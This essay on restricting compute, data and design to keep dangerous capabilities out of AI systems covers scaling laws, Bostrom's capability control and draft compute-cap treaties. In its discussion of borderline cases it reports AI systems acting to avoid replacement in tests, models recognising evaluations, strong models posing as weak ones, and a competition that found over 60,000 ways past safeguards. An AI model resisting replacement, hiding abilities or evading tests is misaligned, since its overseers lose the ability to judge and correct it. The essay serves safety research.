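# Limiting compute, data or architecture to keep dangerous capabilities out of AI systems, as an alternative to alignment

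## How compute, data, size and design determine what a model can do

An AI system can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network only if it has the ability to do so. Some safety proposals would therefore restrict what goes into a system so that it never acquires dangerous abilities. Safety would then depend less on alignment, the more familiar approach, which means making a system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers or users intend. Developers can restrict four things: the computation used in training, the data, the size of the system and its design. Researchers can predict fairly well how these inputs affect average performance, but they are much worse at predicting individual abilities, including the dangerous ones these proposals aim to prevent.

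### How developers build a model

Today's general-purpose AI systems are built around neural networks, programs that contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. During training, the network makes predictions about examples, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and its task is to predict the next token.

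The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet and clean it, and they can remove material on dangerous subjects as they do so. Pretraining then uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as testing whether code works.

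Post-training used to take little compute compared with pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one such stage, fine-tuning on examples, took about 1% as much compute as pretraining for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it estimates that post-training took about 20% of the compute. Even a small amount of post-training can improve a model's performance substantially. Models once needed some 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. Fine-tuning that used about 2% of the original training compute raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% on the same test. The small models did not seem to gain the flexible reasoning across subjects that larger ones show, so this is evidence about only one skill.

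Running a trained model takes further computation, called inference compute. Reasoning systems use extra inference compute to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering, which substantially improves their results on hard mathematics and science questions. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on how it is used after training. Without further training, it can solve harder problems when a user runs it with more inference compute, or when a developer connects it to a web browser, a memory and other tools so that it can work towards a goal over many steps. Developers call that combination an agent.

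Developers can also transfer abilities between models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers produced highly capable students from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can spread abilities quickly, even from models whose parameters a company keeps private.

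Other companies publish their models' parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot supervise their use or recall the copies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Second Key Update* that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed models and that the gap is shrinking.

### Counting the compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

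C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben and colleagues explain the factor of six. Predicting one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, which makes about six operations per parameter per token.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^24 FLOP (6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion). The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, a hundred times as much.

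The formula leaves out some computation, notably the part that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but this rarely changes the estimate much. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

One can also estimate a run's compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed actually achieved. The European Commission accepts both methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its worked example for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, a thousand H100s would complete the 10^24 FLOP run in a little over three weeks.

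A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one, because compute depends as much on the amount of training data (D) as on the number of parameters (N). In two of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A limit on compute could therefore rule out the smaller model and allow the larger one, while a limit on parameters could do the reverse.

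Design separates the two further. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer in which four of 128 experts process each token. For these models, N in the formula should include only the active parameters, those used for a given token. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its training compute more than threefold. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it nonetheless matched the quality of a dense model with 70 billion parameters.

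Better designs also let models reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, by itself cut the number needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty that would halt the most dangerous AI development.

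A model's compute total may also omit some of the computation behind its abilities. The European Commission lets a developer who uses distillation leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, so the student model can have a modest official figure even though its abilities took far more compute to create.

### What scaling predicts

Researchers found that a language model's prediction error, which they call loss, falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. Kaplan and colleagues named these regularities scaling laws in 2020. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the form in most common use:

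L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, and the constant e is the error that no amount of scaling removes, since text is never perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as parameters increase, and the third shrinks as data increase. Researchers estimate a, b, α and β by fitting the curve to smaller models. Returns diminish steadily. If α were 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters would halve the second term, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase.

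This is why compute is attractive to regulate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it tracks overall performance. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs reach lower loss, or prediction error. But a model's danger depends on the particular tasks it can do, and loss predicts performance on those much less reliably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. On some tasks, performance gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then recovers.

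### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. On certain tasks small models did no better than chance, and then, past some scale, performance rose well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples. (Some researchers use "emergent" more loosely for any ability that nobody explicitly trained, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out. The dispute is about the sudden kind.)

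Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came from the way researchers had scored the tasks. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently, will produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% accuracy per token it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. Accuracy per token can therefore improve gradually while the score on the task rises from near zero to about 90%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that if a hidden score rises smoothly with scale and a test records only whether it exceeds some threshold, the test result can jump from 0 to 1 without any jump in the hidden score.

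This explains some of the reported jumps, but not all. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities appeared once pretraining loss reached a tipping point, and that this tipping point remained when they used continuous measures. Lu and colleagues were more sceptical, attributing the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and a growing skill at picking up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the later evidence and conclude that sharp transitions do occur in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and inside the networks. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of internal mechanism.

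A model can gain an ability abruptly while its overall loss curve stays almost smooth. Olsson and colleagues followed language models through training and tested whether they could continue a repeated pattern, such as A B C A B, where the next item should be C. Early on, the models could not use the repetition. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, they formed the internal components that do this, and their use of earlier text improved sharply. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. A possible explanation is that a model learns many separate skills, each fairly abruptly but at different times, so the average improves smoothly.

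The argument about measures may matter less for dangerous abilities. A plan for breaking into a network either works or fails, so the pass-or-fail score is often the one that counts. A smoother measure would give warning only if someone had picked the right one beforehand and was watching it. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would have appeared in models with up to four times the compute. That is a short horizon, since the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Researchers have also looked for early signs inside networks, but Barez and colleagues note that in nearly all of these demonstrations, the researchers already knew which ability had appeared and went back to look for its precursors.

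### The abilities that cause most concern

In late 2026 the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents, alone or in teams. They regularly complete programming jobs that would take a professional a full day or longer. They have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. As recently as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could complete software tasks only half an hour long 80% of the time.

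Four abilities cause the most worry:

- **Biological weapons.** In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build such a weapon.
- **Cyberattack.** AI companies' security analyses indicate that malicious actors, including groups associated with states, already use AI tools in their operations.
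- **Automated AI research.** If each advance in AI speeds up the next, progress could outrun any attempt to respond. It could also yield more efficient algorithms that make up for restrictions on hardware.
- **Autonomous action.** A system that pursues goals over many steps with little supervision can do more damage before anyone notices, and may be harder to stop.

These abilities can cause harm in two ways. In misuse, people use an AI system for bad ends and it produces what they want. For example, Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The same update describes models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious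 advice when asked about unrelated topics, which nobody had trained them to do.

A model that faithfully serves its user will also serve a malicious one, and keeping malicious users out doesn't address the risk from a model with aims of its own. Removing the dangerous capability, where possible, would address both problems.

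## What capability limitation is, and the argument that it can replace alignment

The idea of making AI safe by restricting its abilities predates today's language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines far more capable than people in almost every field. Later writers proposed specific limits and tried to distinguish them from alignment. They often used similar terms for quite different measures, and only some of those measures leave a system without the dangerous ability.

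### Bostrom's two kinds of control

Bostrom treats the control of an advanced AI as a principal-agent problem, a standard problem in economics. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of someone who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer can't tell how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent wants the fee but won't have to live in the chosen house. The engineers of an advanced AI are in the buyer's position.

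Engineers can restrict what an AI can do, which Bostrom calls capability control, or shape what it wants, which he calls motivation selection. Motivation selection corresponds roughly to alignment. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four versions: direct specification (writing explicit goals or rules into the system), domesticity (giving it only modest aims), indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for working out good values) and augmentation (enhancing a system whose motives are already acceptable). Bostrom thought engineers would have to apply either kind of control before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be able to resist.

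Capability control, in his sense, includes four methods:

- **Boxing** isolates the AI. In the extreme case, it receives typed questions and can answer only yes or no.
- **Incentive methods** make cooperation pay. For example, engineers could build an AI whose final goal is to collect secret number sequences, then release them one at a time and destroy the rest if it tries to seize them.
- **Tripwires** shut the project down at a warning sign, such as an attempt to send radio signals or a sudden new skill.
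- **Stunting** hampers the AI itself. Engineers might run it on slow hardware, reduce its memory or restrict its data to a narrow subject such as peptide chemistry.

Of these, only stunting is a form of capability limitation, and Bostrom doubted that developers could stunt an AI enough to make it safe while keeping it useful. Danaher notes that limiting an AI's data overlaps with boxing. For today's models, the two differ mainly in timing. Leaving a subject out of the training data is meant to keep the model from ever learning it, while boxing a trained model by disconnecting it from the internet doesn't remove what it has already learned.

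### Limiting an AI to human levels

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes limiting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human intelligence, so that it is no more capable than an average person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that AI tends to move quickly from human to superhuman performance, as it did within a few months in the game of Go. Without deliberate limits, they argue, an AGI might become superintelligent and escape human control. They use estimates of the brain's capacity as a guide for setting numerical limits.

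| Resource | Estimate for humans | Recommendation for an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | At most 10^15 bits | About 10^7 bits; more than 10 gigabytes is unsafe |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to items in long-term memory |
| Processing time | Up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | Artificial delays, longer for more complex inputs and choices |
| Operations per second | At most 10^17 | No more than a human, combined with other limits |
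| Clock speed | About 200 Hz for a neuron | No fixed figure, because brains do far more in parallel |

The storage limit is far below the estimate for the brain. An AGI might store information much more compactly than people do, and ten gigabytes is close to the size of the compressed text of English Wikipedia. Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought that permanent access to so much knowledge would itself make the system superintelligent in one sense. They took the lower figure, 10^7 bits, from Alan Turing and treated it as enough for a machine to pass for human in conversation. Turing had said only that storage of that size was already practicable, and that he would be surprised if the task required more than 10^9 bits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy do not always distinguish bits from bytes, so their figures are approximate. At two bytes per parameter, ten gigabytes would hold a language model with about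 five billion parameters, and 10^7 bits one with about 600,000.

A limit on operations is less strict than it sounds, because the upper estimate for the brain, 10^17 operations per second, equals the peak speed of about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warned that such a limit would not be enough by itself. Evolution did not necessarily give the brain the most efficient methods, so a machine might achieve more than a person with the same number of operations, even if the limit kept it from thinking faster.

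For this reason they added limits in software. The AGI should be unable to rewrite its own code or buy more computing power online. It should also have human cognitive biases, of which they list fourteen. The planning fallacy, the habit of making over-optimistic plans, would spoil any plan to take over. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of an object, would discourage hacking. Other biases concern the system's values. The bandwagon effect would lead it to adopt the values of the people around it, and conservatism would keep its initial values from changing. Bostrom would call these motivation selection, so even this proposal relies partly on shaping the AI's values.

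Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledged four weaknesses. They assumed that the first AGI would be a neural network that imitates the brain. Preventing self-improvement might be very hard, and might conflict with keeping the system open to correction. General intelligence might be impossible under such tight constraints. And the design could not be extended to a safe superintelligence. Two years later, a shorter version, *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), kept the hardware limits, dropped the list of biases and called on data scientists to collect standard measurements of human limits.

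### Hard limits, removal and suppression

Bostrom wrote about future machines, as did Trazzi and Yampolskiy. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, wrote about the general-purpose models that companies now sell. They argue that developers should stop treating capability control as part of alignment and make it a separate goal. Their main reason is that alignment depends on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, so a model that tries to follow human intentions and values has to judge the situation. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control would instead set limits that hold in every context. For example, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be off limits regardless of who asked or what reason they gave.

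Some researchers reply that a perfectly aligned model would need no such limits, because it would handle its dangerous abilities responsibly. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that people can still mislead a model that relies on context, so developers need absolute prohibitions as a backstop. They also conjecture that attempts to control capabilities cause most of the "alignment tax", the loss of performance that often accompanies alignment training. As support, they point to models that refuse harmless requests because of faulty safeguards, not because they follow instructions poorly.

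"Capability control" in their sense is much broader than capability limitation. It includes choosing the training data, changing the model through further training, and putting safeguards around the finished system. A filter that blocks every answer about enhancing pathogens could count as a hard limit, even if the model could answer accurately without the filter.

Siddiqui and colleagues separate such cases by distinguishing removal from suppression. A suppressed ability is still in the model, though the model normally doesn't show it. An ability has been removed if a clever prompt or a little extra training can't bring it out. Someone with enough data and compute could still teach it to the model again, since they could teach a model almost anything.

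Methods differ in whether they suppress an ability or remove it. Training on examples of good behaviour or on human preferences mainly suppresses abilities. Leaving material out of the training data is meant to remove them, as is unlearning, which is further training to erase particular knowledge or behaviour. However, several studies have found that unlearning leaves traces from which the knowledge can re-emerge. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because users can disable any external filter and retrain the model themselves.

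Refusal training, confinement and monitoring are not capability limitation, because they leave the ability in the model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Confinement restricts what a running system can reach, such as the internet or a bank account. Monitoring checks a system's inputs, outputs or written reasoning so that a person or another program can step in. All three can be useful, and some confinement rules can guarantee that particular actions are impossible. But they fail if someone gets around the safeguard or steals the model.

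Safety engineers make a similar distinction, though they don't always apply it in the same way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It separates the claim that a system could cause serious harm but is restricted from the claim that it couldn't cause such harm, however anyone modified or used it. The first claim also requires assurance that nobody will steal the model or modify it to get round the restriction. The paper gives refusal training as an example of the second kind of argument, even though further training can undo a refusal.

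### Borderline cases

A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it has not had its capabilities limited. Its safety depends on the refusal holding against the many people who try to get around it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

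Suppose instead that the model never learned the chemistry but can search the web. The model and search tool together may then have the ability that the model lacks. Trazzi and Yampolskiy raised an early version of this problem when they worried about an offline copy of Wikipedia. A model may also work out what it lacks by combining harmless facts from a user's prompt. A claim that a system lacks an ability should therefore specify the system's tools, memory and compute budget, since a test of the bare model shows only what the model can do alone. If the developer blocks the search tool to keep the ability out, part of the safety comes from confinement.

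A weak model with bad goals counts as limited. It may be disposed to deceive its developers or avoid replacement but lack the ability to do so effectively. Safety researchers separate a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning how often and in what circumstances it uses those capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that AI systems have already used limited abilities to undermine human control in some test scenarios, for example to avoid replacement, but judges those abilities insufficient for a full loss of control. In such cases, the systems are safe only because they are weak. A replacement for alignment would have to provide this kind of safety, which is lost once a system is no longer weak.

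A strong model that performs badly when tested can look exactly like a weak one. Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine trying to pass for human would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. Trazzi and Yampolskiy use the phrase "artificial stupidity" for both deliberate errors and real limits. It covers a video-game character that could aim perfectly but is designed to miss its first shot, and also a program that has too little memory to do a task.

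The problem already arises in practice, because some present models can detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often produced text saying that it seemed to be in an evaluation, and concluded that its own tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Even without this problem, a system might behave worse than anything testers find. Testers can uncover more of what a system might do by giving it tools, using a version without refusal training or slightly modifying its internal workings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* nonetheless concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

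### The argument for replacing alignment

Few people who favour capability limits claim that they make alignment unnecessary. That claim needs a longer argument, with five premises:

1. Catastrophe requires certain capabilities.
2. Limits on a system's inputs or design can keep these capabilities out.
3. Developers or inspectors can verify that the capabilities are absent.
4. A system without them is still worth having.
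5. Everyone who could build an unlimited system is held to the limit for as long as needed.

Therefore, nobody needs to solve alignment.

The first premise makes capability the thing to control, because a system that can't contribute to a catastrophe won't do so, whatever its goals or its users' goals. But the relevant abilities depend on the threat. Knowledge of pathogens matters most for misuse, while loss of control depends more on planning, evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, and doing AI research. A defender of the argument needs a list of abilities that covers both threats, and the second premise has to hold for every ability on it.

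Verification is a separate premise because a limit may fail without anyone noticing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that verification is unusually demanding because researchers must show that nobody can make the system do something, including attackers who use methods the testers never tried. AI researchers normally try to show that a system can do something, and one successful demonstration may be enough. Siddiqui and colleagues describe certifying that an ability is absent rather than hidden as an open problem.

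A developer could satisfy the other premises and avoid dangerous capabilities by building nothing, or by building something too weak to be useful. The fourth premise rules this out, because limits are an alternative to alignment only if people can still get much of what they want from AI under them.

The fifth extends the argument from one system to the world. In *Building safer AGI by introducing artificial stupidity*, an online discussion of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's proposal, a commenter objected that it would work only if everyone adopted it, while each developer had a selfish reason to make its AI slightly smarter than its competitors'. The limits must also last "for as long as needed", which, if they are to replace alignment, means as long as anyone could build the dangerous systems, possibly forever. If people expect to lift the limits once researchers have solved alignment, they have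 only postponed the problem.

### Buying time and adding a layer

A weaker claim is that capability limits give researchers more time. The premises then need to hold only temporarily, provided that researchers use the time to find a lasting solution. Another weaker claim is that limits add one layer of defence. A limit then needs only to make some disasters less likely or harder to cause, and it can be imperfect as long as other safeguards catch some of what it misses.

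*Superintelligence 20*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his view that capability control is a short-term measure to buy time and that people will eventually need to select the motives of AI systems. Another instalment, *Superintelligence 13*, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, since someone less careful may build an unrestricted system that overtakes the controlled one. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI could still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation. Trazzi and Yampolskiy take a similar position. In the online discussion, one of them suggested using AIs less capable than humans to help design safer ones, or testing them in an isolated environment.

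Siddiqui and colleagues argue for combining several safeguards. They accept that perfect removal is difficult and that no single method is enough, but they think it is worth making dangerous abilities harder to extract, since most attackers have limited resources. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise presents removing harmful material from training data as one safeguard among several, and warns that developers can hardly be sure of finding all such material in very large datasets. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes avoiding hazardous capabilities in a wider research programme, with separate work on systems that lack autonomy, generality or high intelligence.

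Two lines of work come closer to replacing alignment. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), this approach does not rely on alignment training, because it tries to remove the source of misalignment by building systems that aren't agents. The other is the argument in *The Alignment Trap* (2025) that machine learning cannot produce reliably safe systems, partly because developers would need abundant examples of rare disasters to train on, which is a contradiction. One response the paper lists is to limit the power of AI systems to a level at which people can still verify their safety. If this argument is right, capability limits become more important, but it doesn't establish that they can replace alignment. That would also require showing that the limits work,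 that systems can still be useful under them, and that everyone keeps to them.

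## Capping the compute used in training

Proposals for a hard limit on AI usually call for a compute cap, a rule that forbids training runs above a certain number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, describes limiting what a model can do as preferable. But no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Training compute serves as a substitute because it can be counted and roughly tracks performance.

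Inspectors can also trace the hardware. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which can't be copied almost for free as text or code can. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands supplies. A data centre with 100,000 top-end chips is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to detect.

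A cap has to take effect before a dangerous model exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. Once someone has trained it, governments would have to monitor very small clusters, and the owner would find it very hard to prove to a rival state that no copies remained.

### Two draft treaties

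*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of such an agreement, with two thresholds. States would ban developing, possessing or using any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold". Developers could build systems between 10^21 FLOP, the "Danger Threshold", and 10^24 FLOP only under regulation, which might include outside audits, security requirements and predictions of dangerous capabilities. A separate clause would ban human-level AI regardless of how much compute it took.

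Miotti treated both thresholds as imperfect proxies. He expected dangerous systems to need less compute as methods improved, so he proposed that the parties meet at least once a year to review the moratorium. An international agency could lift it if there were compelling evidence that human-level AI could be built and used safely.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its much more detailed draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The draft has these rules for training:

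| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden, even for models that predate the agreement |
| Other runs above 10^22 FLOP | Only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only with methods on an approved list |
| Runs below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

Developers seeking approval would have to show their code and data to the technical body. The body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities, and could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

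The post-training rule deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. A treaty could not recall the copies, but it could stop people from improving them with large amounts of further training. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the rule would still allow further training worth 2.5% of that. In the earlier example of mathematical word problems, a similar share was enough to improve a small model considerably.

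To enforce the thresholds, states would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The drafters chose this number to fit the limits on training. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

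Inspectors would then check whether the chips in declared facilities were training new models or only running existing ones. They would need physical access at first, because the drafters expect secure monitoring devices built into the chips to take two to five years to develop. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. The coalition would also monitor chip factories and normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. It would use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find hidden projects.

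The most controversial part of the draft would have states control or prohibit research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on more efficient AI chips and on spreading a training run across many sites. Narrow applications would remain legal. The drafters call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but argue that capabilities grow through both more compute and better methods, so limiting only one would let them keep growing through the other. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for inspectors to interview.

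The cap is about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Even DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier that year, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The drafters chose a low cap mainly because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities and setting the cap too high could be disastrous, and because a low cap leaves a margin for more efficient training methods. If that margin shrank quickly, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the thresholds for thirty days, after which the change would need American and Chinese approval.

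Neither treaty is meant to replace alignment. MIRI's conditions for lifting the restrictions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, so its cap gives researchers time to do that work.

### Thresholds in existing law

Some laws already use compute thresholds, but they impose duties on developers who cross them rather than capping training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed this threshold by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents, and the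 largest developers must also publish a safety framework.

An outdated threshold does less damage in such a law than in a treaty. A threshold that is too high exempts some models from extra testing under the law, but under a treaty it lets developers legally build the systems the treaty was supposed to prevent.

### How better methods erode a cap

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability. MIRI's drafters assume that the amount falls to a third each year, which would make it 81 times smaller after four years. A run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would then produce abilities that first took about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the largest runs of 2025. To hold abilities constant, the authorities would have to lower the cap to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

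Sixteen H100s could finish a run of that size in nine days, so inspectors would also have to watch much smaller clusters. If the 16-chip limit fell in the same proportion, it would be a fifth of one H100. That is about the power of a consumer computer, since MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

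The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range from roughly two to six. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar estimate, about 3.5 times a year, based on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. This estimate includes post-training, but an important part of it rests on only two families of models.

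Other methods give much higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability and gives a median of about 10× a year, but the comparisons range from 2× to 400×, and the authors consider the method quite unreliable. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. He found a median of 16× a year and an average, weighted by his own judgement, of 60×.

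Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed most of this evidence in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The table shows how different rates would affect a cap of 10^24 FLOP if they lasted four years.

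| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute first needed for what the cap now allows | Cap needed to hold abilities constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 3 times | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10 times | 10^28 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP |
| 50 times | 6 × 10^30 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP |

At Ho's best guess, the cap would have to fall to a level that a single H100 could reach in just over a day. Nobody knows whether such a rate could continue for four years, especially under a cap, so the last row is hardly a forecast.

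The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top scores on the tests researchers use to compare them. Comparing a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. Ho notes that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

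Better algorithms account for only part of the gains. Ho thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data, including text written by other models. Distillation can also make a model look very efficient, because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A worldwide cap might reduce the gains from distillation by preventing developers from training stronger teachers above the limit, but it would not stop them from improving their data. MIRI's draft would therefore also control methods of selecting and generating data.

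Barnett also says that developers might get around a cap by spreading one large training run across many small clusters, each of them legal, or by giving a permitted model more inference compute to get dangerous results. Governments could respond with stricter limits on hardware, but Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

### Whether better methods depend on large-scale compute

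The table assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a cap, but they might improve more slowly, because some improvements work best in large models. Forethought, a research organisation, gives an invented example in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, in which a new method halves the compute needed for a run of 10^15 FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10^25. Researchers who could not train at the larger scale would miss most of the benefit, and might never notice how useful the method is.

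Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much past progress was of this kind. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested changes made the model 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM, an older network design. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

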